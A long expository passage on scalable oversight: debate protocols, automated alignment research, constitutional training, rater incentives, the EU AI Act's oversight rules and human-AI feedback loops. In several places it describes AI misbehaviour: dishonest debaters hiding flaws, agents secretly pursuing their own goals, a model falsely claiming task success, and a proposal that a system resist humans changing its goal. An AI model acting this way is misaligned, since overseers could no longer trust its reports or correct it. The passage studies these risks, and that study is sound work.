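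The number of answers needed for checking grows with *K*<sup>2</sup>. When *K* is large, even a small error in a prediction can matter, so the raters have to measure the disputed share to a precision of roughly 1/*K*. Doubling the precision of a survey takes four times as many answers. The first task therefore needs about 2,500 times as many answers as the second. The constants in the published protocol are also very large, and even with *K* at 1 it requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A better analysis could presumably reduce that number, but for now the result shows only how the number of answers grows, not that collecting them is practical.

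The condition also limits how much a slight bias among the raters can change the outcome. Suppose ideal raters would lead to a yes two thirds of the time, and *K* is 5. If the real raters lean towards no by 2 points on every question, the chance of a yes stays above 56%. If they lean by 4 points, it could fall below half. But because *d* is the largest shift on any question, it is close to 1 if nearly all raters get even one question wrong, and the condition then guarantees nothing useful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave it as an open problem whether debate can work with judges who are wrong about some questions.

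The protocol also requires the first debater to write out its whole argument in steps that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's reasoning is short. Debaters would then have to explore only part of it, as in the original proposal, which brings back an older problem.

### Flaws that nobody can find

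In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report on debates about physics questions with human debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters made vague claims and later reinterpreted them. To prevent this, the researchers introduced cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. But they found no remedy for arguments with a flaw that neither side can locate.

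They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but finding those numbers is extremely hard. A dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number *X* and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong, but that it doesn't know which.

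A judge might see through this example, because the honest proof is much easier to check. In the physics debates, Barnes and Christiano found no such difference. A dishonest debater can pick a relevant claim that has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, argue for it, and repeat. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected several false claims to use as support.

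Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and the judge checks ten at random. She finds the false step 1% of the time. The rest of the time she sees what she would see in an honest argument. If the argument could fail only when at least 200 steps were false, ten checks would find a false step in a failed argument at least 89% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They doubt that many important decisions have arguments like that, and think amplification may have the same limitation.

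### Estimating where the flaw might be

The 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues offers a partial solution, in which the second debater no longer has to find the flaw:

1. A "prover" gives an answer and splits the argument for it into a few smaller claims.
2. An "estimator" states how likely each claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
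4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

Apart from a reward for its opening answer, the prover earns points only for correctly stating whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, with more points for larger errors. Suppose one of ten claims is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one percentage point, so hiding the flaw earns the prover very little.

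But an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many of its claims. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. This must hold no matter which changes occur together.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to change, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. Here ρ is 4. For an argument in which all 100 claims must be true, ρ is 100. If exactly one claim, chosen at random, is false, each claim has only a 1% chance of being false, but the conclusion always fails. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, which caused an error in its main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected the error.

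A prover that knows the answers to all its smaller claims is guaranteed a positive average score against any estimator if the argument is stable. If the prover is dishonest, an estimator with moderately more computing power can keep the prover's average score close to zero, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments to avoid accepting false ones. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems with a simpler protocol. It also proves that its protocol is in a sense the best possible, unless one assumes more about the structure of human judgements.

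These guarantees may take a lot of work to achieve. In the 2025 protocol, each extra claim in a split multiplies the estimator's maximum workload by more than eight. With ρ at 4 and five levels of splitting, an honest prover's guaranteed score could be as low as 1/4,096, which is very little to learn from. The theorem also treats the human answer in the last round as the truth, so if people are reliably wrong about that question, the protocol rewards the wrong answer.

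### Debate in experiments

Debate seems to help human judges somewhat. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate improved people's accuracy but not that of weaker AI judges. This is a problem for developers who would like to replace paid judges with cheap models. The paper also warns of "judge hacking", where debaters learn to exploit a judge's biases.

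Many of the encouraging results may be weak evidence about the hardest cases. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that most come from experiments where the judge can't see the reference material. A debater can then help just by quoting it. Such results don't show that debate would help a judge who has all the material but can't follow it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight in four games. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. For the same gap in ability between overseer and system, it succeeded most often in debate.

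### Errors that pass every check

Amplification and debate both assume that people can judge the smallest questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers research where that may not be true. In the plan it examines, AI agents help check whether the next generation of agents secretly pursues its own goals. Researchers combine the results into an overall safety assessment. If it looks good enough, they deploy the new agents, which then help assess their successors. A mistake in one generation can therefore affect all later ones.

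Much of this research involves judgements that people often get wrong, such as how far an experiment on a weak model applies to a stronger one. Nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so researchers have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests. Outside information that would show whether their judgements are right isn't available in time.

A single study can contain an error that reviewers miss. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to a model that it is being tested.

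Even if every study is sound, people can combine the results badly. Suppose each of ten studies has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave, and there is a 5% chance that this theory is wrong in a way that makes them all miss the system, the chance is at least 5%. Reviewers could carefully check each study, find no errors, and still be badly overconfident because they treated the studies as independent.

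Splitting the assessment into smaller questions doesn't remove this problem. Each answer is a probability, and the errors in those probabilities overlap in complicated ways, so combining the answers is harder than in most debate and amplification protocols, where it is straightforward. According to the paper, splitting is still useful if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but how often this is true of safety research is left open.

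These claims about future research are arguments rather than measurements, though the paper does cite some current failures. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples when given impossible coding tasks. The paper acknowledges that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Human researchers also share blind spots, as when 19th-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light. Later experiments corrected them, but a wrong safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

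The paper suggests that one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of research while another team, also with an agent's help, tries to find them. This would give a miss rate for planted errors, but not for mistakes that both teams share.

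## Whose values and interests the mediators bring in

A mediator who gets all the facts right can still steer a system away from what its principal wants, because she has values and interests of her own. School governors who decide how an AI tutor should treat pupils bring in their values. An office manager who approves orders quickly because her bonus depends on speed is acting on her interests. Organisations can write values down for others to inspect, but interests are harder to see.

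### Principles applied by an AI grader

In RLHF, values reach a model through thousands of separate choices by raters. Constitutional AI, a method that Bai and colleagues introduced in 2022, replaces many of those choices with a written list of principles, called a constitution, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly." An AI grader compares two replies and picks the one that better fits a given principle. Developers then train the model on the grader's choices much as they would on a human's.

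The people who write the principles are still mediators, and each has far more influence than a rater. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers written principles more transparent than RLHF, because the public can read and debate them, while the choices of paid raters are opaque. Parents could read an AI tutor's principles and object to a particular line, but they could hardly do the same with 50,000 rater choices.

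On the other hand, one badly drafted principle can affect everything the model writes. Suppose one principle in fifty accidentally favours replies that contain a safety warning, and the grader uses a principle picked at random for each comparison. If the other 49 are indifferent to warnings, a reply with a warning beats one without it 51% of the time. With β at 0.1, as in the earlier example of confident replies, training then raises the share of replies with warnings from 50% to about 60%, in recipes as well as medical advice. One rater in a thousand with the same preference would raise it to only 50.5%.

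Drafters also have to choose how specific to be. *C3AI* (2025) cites work by Kundu and colleagues in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced relatively harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control over behaviour. The more specific a principle is, the more it depends on the drafter's foresight and the less it leaves to the grader's interpretation. *C3AI* also notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model follows any particular principle in its constitution, so the public could read the principles developers had chosen without knowing whether the model followed them.

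### A constitution from a public panel

If a few sentences have this much influence, it matters who writes them. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, let members of the public do much of the work. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, and proceeded as follows:

1. They recruited 1,002 adults in the United States who matched the population in age, gender, income and geography. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI.
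2. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements. This left 275 statements, and participants cast 38,252 votes in total.
4. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other.
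5. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements, merged similar ones and reworded them as instructions to the grader.
6. They trained one model on this public constitution and another on the constitution that Anthropic used for its Claude models at the time. Everything else about the training was the same.

The scoring rule protects a large minority. If 95% of both groups agree with a statement, it scores 0.90. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agree, it scores 0.38, even if the first group is so large that most participants agree. The cut-off was about 0.72, so at least roughly 72% of each group agreed with every statement that passed.

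*Alignment as Jurisprudence* nevertheless calls the process a kind of majority rule, and that description is reasonable for smaller minorities. If 5% of participants, spread evenly over the two groups, reject a statement that everyone else accepts, the statement still scores 0.90 and passes easily.

The researchers were mediators too. They left out "The AI should report illegal activity" because a principle can't give a chatbot the means to do so. They also changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". Any polite reply satisfies the original, but the new version always favours the more respectful reply, even if it is less clear. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such steps involve judgement, and had two or three people do the sorting and merging independently before agreeing on a result.

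About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The models performed similarly on most tests:

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating) | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
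| Harmlessness (Elo rating) | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

Huang and colleagues summarise the models as equivalent on the last two tests, although they found the difference in harmlessness "only just statistically significant". That difference is small, since a 22-point Elo lead means winning about 53% of comparisons. The public model also showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

Some differences in the models' behaviour fit the differences between their constitutions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But the public model refused more often on questions of political opinion, so its answers matched the views of every American political group less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the principles about impartiality.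 The participants may have wanted a chatbot that stays out of politics, but a vote for "unbiased" doesn't show whether they meant "present all sides" or "decline to answer".

The researchers also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. An AI tutor that has to be both honest and encouraging must choose how to describe a bad essay, and the people who voted for those principles haven't told it which matters more. Huang and colleagues say such trade-offs need much more human input.

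Other methods try to preserve disagreement. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix describes "jury learning", which models several evaluators separately instead of averaging them, and the "Habermas Machine", which imitates a structured debate where people present and revise competing views. LaCroix argues that shared values, such as justice and welfare, are too abstract to guide a system's behavior. He also thinks companies have commercial reasons to prefer a product with one consistent set of answers, so they will tend to smooth over disagreements unless they make a definite commitment not to.

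### Cases that nobody has met before

Panels and governors mostly judge situations they know something about, but Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, worries about unfamiliar ones. He argues that people's moral instincts developed in a narrow range of circumstances and may fail outside it, much as a machine-learning system can fail on inputs unlike its training data.

In Dai's example, someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient. She has to decide whether she may shut it down, and whether it makes a difference if she saves it first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures live in other copies of the game. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default, because it might waste resources that could do more good elsewhere. A mediator with an excellent record on ordinary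 questions could do no better than chance on questions like these, and nobody could tell that from her record.

One critic replied that reflection is the greater danger. A person with a grand theory of society may conclude that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, and be stopped only by a gut feeling that this is wrong. Dai later suggested using instinct and reflection to check each other. That is sensible advice for the person in this example, but it doesn't help the player much, because she has never applied her instincts or her theories to such creatures.

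### Aiming at better judges

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that an AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. The system would have to predict what people would want under those conditions, and would act where those wishes agree. If the school governors now want the tutor to give hints before answers, but would change their minds if they better understood how children learn, the system would aim at the view they would hold with that understanding.

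The attraction of aiming the system at what wiser governors would want is that the target would no longer include the actual governors' haste and ignorance. But nobody can observe what wiser governors would want. If the system reports that they would abolish homework, the actual governors have no direct way to check.

Dai's own proposal gives actual people a temporary role. The system's ultimate goal would be whatever idealised humans would conclude, such as simulated people living together in a safe and familiar environment where nobody can manipulate them. Simulating them would take too much computing power, so the designers would give the system a hint that it can learn from actual humans in the meantime. If power or manipulation later corrupted those humans, the system might by then be able to work out its goal without them.

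This would treat a mediator's systematic errors as flaws in the evidence instead of part of the goal. To do that, the system has to know which of her habits are errors, and as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, it can't learn that from her behaviour alone. Dai also thinks the system should resist attempts by actual humans to change its ultimate goal, because they might be corrupt in a way it can't detect. That protects the goal from bad mediators, but it also prevents any mediator from correcting the goal if the designers have defined "idealised" badly.

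### Could a prediction replace a committee?

Suppose a hospital's ethics committee takes a month to answer a question, and an AI system can predict in a second what the committee would conclude after a year of study. The hospital might be tempted to stop holding meetings.

One participant in the discussion of Dai's proposal objected that people in a situation may know something that people reasoning about it from a distance don't. The writer Christopher Hitchens considered waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, then let people waterboard him and quickly changed his mind. Another participant replied that idealised judges could choose to have any experience they thought they needed, when they were ready for it. But they might decline an unpleasant one, even if it mattered to the people affected by their decision. The system would also have to predict what the experience would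 teach them. Hitchens had presumably thought about waterboarding before he defended it, and he still couldn't predict his own reaction.

A further objection is that idealised people are only predictions of real ones, and the predictions may be inaccurate. On this view, they have no better judgement than real people, and their advantage is that a system can consult them when real people aren't available, for instance when it needs answers a thousand times a second. A simulated person might also realise she is in a simulation and answer differently.

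The hospital could test the system by comparing its predictions with the committee's decisions. Agreement in 95% of routine cases would be good evidence that it can predict routine decisions. But the system is meant to predict what a wiser committee would decide, so its answer should differ when the real committee is wrong. When the two disagree, the system may have made an error or found an improvement, and the comparison can't show which. For now, this is a reason to use such predictions as drafts for the committee to discuss before it makes the decision.

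Some people in the discussion hoped instead that training could rid the human supervisors of these weaknesses. Dai doubted that it could do so reliably, and warned that giving a small group so much power could itself corrupt them.

### What the mediator gets paid for

A mediator may also depart from what her principal wants for reasons other than power. Economists study such conflicts as principal-agent problems, in which the agent may want something different from what the principal wants or know something the principal doesn't. LaCroix treats AI systems as the agents, but economists developed the framework for people, such as employers and employees, so it also applies to mediators, who are agents of whoever asked them to judge.

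LaCroix lists three kinds of gap in information, and all of them affect a developer who hires raters:

- **Hidden action:** the developer can't see whether a rater read both replies before choosing.
- **Hidden information:** the developer can't be sure before hiring her that she understands medicine.
- **Non-verifiability:** even if the developer suspects carelessness, it may be impossible to prove to a court, because careful raters also disagree.

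In the economic theory, conflicting interests do no harm if the principal can see everything, because she can write a contract that rewards the right behaviour. An agent who shares all her aims can still act wrongly if information is missing. A developer therefore has to ask how a rater could gain from behaviour that nobody observes. If the pay is 20p per comparison, a rater who takes three minutes over each one earns £4 an hour, and one who takes 30 seconds earns £24. Huang and colleagues paid their raters by the hour, which removes this reason to rush but doesn't reward concentration.

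Blame has similar effects. Suppose stopping a good action costs *S* and allowing a harmful one costs *H*. It is then best to stop an action if the chance that it is harmful is above

*S* / (*S* + *H*)

The office manager's own costs can differ greatly from her employer's:

| Whose costs | Stopping a good order | Allowing a harmful order | Stop if the chance of harm is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
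| The office's | £10 | £1,000 | 1% |
| A manager who would lose her job over a fraud | £1 | £20,000 | 0.005% |
| A manager with a bonus for speed | £20 | £40 | 33% |

Suppose everyone agrees that an order has a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent. The office would want it to go ahead, but the frightened manager stops it. If the chance is 10%, the office would want to stop the order, but the manager with the bonus lets it through. Neither manager has misjudged the risk, so training them to recognise fraud wouldn't help, though changing the bonus might.

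### The person who takes the blame

In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The operator protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Htin applies the idea to the fatal Uber crash. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. The driver had been streaming a television programme, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat, but Htin argues that blaming her excused the failures in the system's design.

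Htin also describes social workers who use software to help decide on child welfare or housing benefits. People blame them for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a tragedy follows, and for enforcing its bias if they follow it and it discriminates. Social workers therefore have reason to choose whichever decision is easier to defend, which may not be the one they think is best for the child. Because they take the blame, their employer has less reason to pay for better software.

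American courts often judge negligence by the Learned Hand formula, which treats a party as negligent for omitting a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm and *L* the size of the loss. If an earlier warning for the driver would cost $50,000 and prevent a 1% chance of a $10 million loss, leaving it out is negligent, because the warning costs less than the expected loss of $100,000.

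The formula is much harder to apply to a doctor who has to check an AI system's diagnosis. Htin argues that if the system detects tumours from patterns no human eye can see, the burden of checking is practically infinite. He would therefore place more of the duty on the companies. A company that uses AI would have to design work that people can do. If nobody could explain a harm, the court would presume that the developer was negligent unless the developer could show that it had followed a recognised safety standard.

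Chiodo and colleagues suggest British asbestos rulings as another model for cases where nobody can tell whose decision caused the harm. When workers developed cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, the courts made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it caused, without proof of which one had caused the disease. Chiodo and colleagues would still hold an operator responsible for malice or serious negligence. That exception matters because a mediator who could never be blamed would have one less reason to read what she approves.

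### Raters who lie

Raters may also have an interest in how the model behaves. For example, a rater who wants a chatbot to favour a political party can misreport her preferences to steer it that way. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this kind of misreporting in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

One of their examples has two raters and two kinds of reply. Suppose the first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about caution. Reply A is moderately brief and moderately cautious, while Reply B is very brief and not cautious at all. The system picks the reply with the higher total score.

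| | Reply A | Reply B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First rater's true score | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater's true score | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| First rater's score if she pretends to dislike caution | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if she pretends | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first rater gets the reply she prefers by pretending, and the second gets nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with one existing method, a single dishonest rater can in the worst case make the result almost as bad as possible for the group. She does it by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about but that happens to go with the reply she wants.

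Designers would like a "strategyproof" method, in which no rater can ever gain by lying. But a voting theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite shows that if three or more outcomes can win, the only strategyproof rule is to let one voter decide everything. Suppose one of ten raters decides, and she slightly prefers style A to style B, while the other nine love B and get nothing from A. She picks A, which gives the group about a tenth of the satisfaction that B would have. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with *k* raters, every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible result in the worst case.

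They get around the theorem by assuming that the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently of the others. Their method estimates how much weight each rater gives to each feature and then takes the median. If five raters give caution weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean and the median are both 3. If the last rater claims 500, the mean jumps to 102, but the median stays at 3. Because the method estimates the weights from noisy choices, a rater can still gain a little by lying, but the limit on that gain roughly halves when each rater makes four times as many comparisons.

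A median also ignores how strongly people feel. If four raters mildly dislike a feature (−1 each) and three badly need it (+10 each), the median is −1, so the system avoids it, even though the group as a whole would be better off with it. The median doesn't protect against a dishonest majority either. These results are theoretical, so they don't show how often real raters lie, or how much one liar among thousands could change the outcome.

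### Majorities with a shared cause

Taking a majority vote is a common way to reduce the influence of any one mediator. If three mediators are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third mediators add nothing. Most real groups are somewhere in between. Suppose that in 30% of cases a shared cause, such as a misleading instruction or a common employer, leads all three to the same verdict, which is wrong 10% of the time. In the other 70% they judge independently. The majority is then wrong in

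0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2.8% ≈ 5%

of cases. Adding more mediators helps less and less:

| Number of mediators | Independent | Shared cause in 30% of cases | Always the same mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 3.6% | 10% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 10% |

When the mediators' errors share a cause, the error rate never falls below 3%, however many people vote. Interests are an especially likely shared cause, because an organisation usually pays all its mediators in the same way. A speed bonus that tempts one manager to approve a doubtful order also tempts her colleagues.

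Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, conclude from similar reasoning that a less reliable technical safety measure can be worth more than a better one if it fails in different circumstances from the measures already in place. This applies to people too. Suppose an order needs approval from two managers, and the first misses 10% of harmful orders. A second manager who misses the same ones adds nothing, but replacing that second manager with an outsider who misses 15%, for unrelated reasons, reduces the joint miss rate to 1.5%.

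### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include biometrics, law enforcement and employment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products such as machinery and medical devices.

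According to the text of the Act reproduced by the data-protection firm DATUREX, the overseer must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state. The non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page adds that overseers should be aware of the risk of relying too much on the system.

Such a duty can secure things that an inspector can check, for example by pressing the stop button, looking at the display or reading the overseer's training records. The duty also falls on companies before anything goes wrong, which gives them a reason to design the overseer's job properly instead of waiting to blame her. Chiodo and colleagues argue that the word "effectively" probably rules out a set-up in which the human can only let a result through or stop it, but they point out that the Act doesn't say which set-up a company should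 use instead.

An inspector can't easily check whether the overseer will pay attention on an ordinary afternoon, or whether she would dare to stop a system that earns her employer money. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, AI governance specialists warn that oversight depends on the overseer's training, authority and understanding of AI, and isn't meant to deal with every risk. Htin goes further, arguing that if a law demands vigilance that people can't sustain, the overseer breaches her duty just by doing the job and becomes the obvious person to blame.

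The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. In the text reproduced by the law firm activemind.legal, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much a second check helps depends on how independent the two judgements are. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both confirm a false match 1% of the time. This rises to 3.7% if a shared cause determines both verdicts in 30% of cases, and to 10% if they always agree. Recital 73 of the Act, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. They may therefore share an employer, training and time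 pressure. If the second person also sees the first one's verdict before deciding, the two verifications are hardly separate.

The two-person requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate there. A single officer may then confirm a match, and a false match in these areas can lead to someone's arrest or deportation.

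## Feedback loops between AI systems and human judgement

Two people who have learned from the same AI system may make the same mistakes, as may two officers with the same employer. The system learns from people's judgements, and using it changes the judgements they make next. If developers train the next version on those changed judgements, a small systematic error can grow with each cycle, even if nobody adds a new one.

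### A simple model of the loop

This model is only an illustration. Suppose teachers give long essays 2 marks too many. A marking program that learns from them exaggerates the bias by a factor *a*. If *a* is 1.5, the program gives long essays 3 marks too many. The teachers then consult the program and take a share *s* of each judgement from it, while the rest still comes from their own original standard. If *b*<sub>0</sub> is the original bias and *b* is the bias in the current round, then

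next round's bias = (1 − *s*) × *b*<sub>0</sub> + *s* × *a* × *b*

When *s* × *a* is below 1, the bias settles at *b*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *s*) / (1 − *sa*). Otherwise it keeps growing. With *a* at 1.5:

| Share taken from the program (*s*) | Extra marks after one round | After ten rounds | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 8.0 |
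| 0.7 | 2.7 | 10.8 | No limit |

At 0.4, the bias settles at 1.5 times its original size, but at 0.7 it grows until it reaches the end of the marking scale. After one round, the teachers could hardly tell the two cases apart.

The loop makes the bias worse only if the program exaggerates it. If *a* is 1, the bias stays at 2 marks, and a program with no bias would reduce it. The formula assumes the teachers keep their original standard for the part they judge themselves. If that standard shifts to match their latest marks, each round multiplies the bias by 1 − *s* + *sa*. With *a* at 1.5 and *s* at 0.4, the bias then grows by 20% a round without levelling off.

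### Small biases that an AI system magnifies

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested one turn of such a loop. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. It classified 65.3% of new groups as "more sad", so the bias grew from 3 percentage points to 15. In the simple model, *a* was about 5.

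The network exaggerated the human bias because the human answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers, with 3% switched to create a slight bias, its own bias was also 3 points. When they used random answers with the same slight bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If a network can't predict an answer from the faces, it does best by always giving the more common one. Random errors therefore made a systematic error worse here, though they would have averaged out in a mean.

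Next, 50 new people did the task alongside the network. They answered first, then saw the network's answer and could change their own, which they did in 33% of disagreements. Their first answers also drifted toward "more sad", which they chose 49.9% of the time before working with the network, 50.7% in the first 50 trials with it and 61.4% in the last 50. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answers for the same faces, so they weren't simply copying it.

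The bias didn't grow when people took the network's place in the chain. Participants changed their answer in only 11% of disagreements with another person. But when the researchers presented the same human answers as an AI's, participants changed their answer in 32% of disagreements, and the share of "more sad" among their first answers drifted to 54.6%. Both the network's stronger bias and people's readiness to learn from an AI seem to contribute to the growth in bias.

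By the end, people had adopted about three quarters of the network's bias. With *s* at 0.75 and *a* at 5, *s* × *a* is nearly 4, well above the threshold for unlimited growth. However, nobody trained a second network on the changed answers, and a 15-point bias can't grow fivefold again when the maximum is 50. People also saw the faces for only half a second, so they had little to base their own judgement on.

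A different task gave a much smaller *s*. People estimated what share of moving dots went to the right, and a program they worked with overestimated it by 25 points. Their own estimates rose by about 2 points over 30 trials, and a longer follow-up found a bias of about 5 points. That puts *s* at roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so the loop would settle unless the system magnified the bias by a factor of at least five. Participants also thought an accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal.

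Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of a "financial manager". After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. A control group who saw abstract patterns showed no such rise. Glickman and Sharot replicated the dots and image results, but left open how long the effects last.

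### Opinions that lock in

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) presents a mathematical model of a feedback loop that connects many people through one AI system. Each person makes noisy measurements of some quantity, such as how well a drug works. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result, and each person combines that report with her own measurements. She treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes her earlier beliefs. She therefore counts her own evidence twice and becomes overconfident, and the AI passes her overconfidence on to everyone else.

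Suppose there are *n* people, the AI gives each person's belief a weight λ<sub>1</sub>, and each person gives the AI's report a weight λ<sub>2</sub>, where 1 means as much trust as in one's own belief. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to settle on a false value if

*n* × λ<sub>1</sub> × λ<sub>2</sub> > 1

and certain to reach the truth otherwise. Above the threshold, genuine evidence still accumulates steadily, but the double-counted evidence grows exponentially, so early errors outweigh anything people learn later.

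With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, but the weights may shrink as the group grows. If the AI takes a plain average, each person gets a weight of 0.01, and the group locks in only if people trust the AI's report more than their own beliefs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

The researchers also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four controversial topics. Over many rounds, these agents consulted an "authority" that in fact took its views from the group. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale. But the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, and the agents received no new facts. The simulation shows that lock-in can happen when agents communicate in ordinary language, as well as in a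 mathematical model, but it is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in what people wrote across 837,989 conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long since superseded. For ideas about morality, politics or religion, variety fell over time in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 ones. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at each of the three version changes they could study. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after version changes, but only two results were statistically significant.

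Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. The measure also doesn't test the hypothesis directly, because people who type a narrower range of ideas into a chatbot may just have learned what it is useful for, and they may still disagree with one another as much as before.

### Conversations that users rate highly

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), a team that included Anthropic staff, studied how chatbots may affect users' judgement in ordinary use. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looking for those that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their own values. For example, some users asked who was right in a quarrel with a partner and accepted the verdict, and others sent messages the chatbot had drafted without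 changing them. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and they couldn't follow what people did afterwards or know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. The ratings therefore don't show that users prefer to have their judgement weakened.

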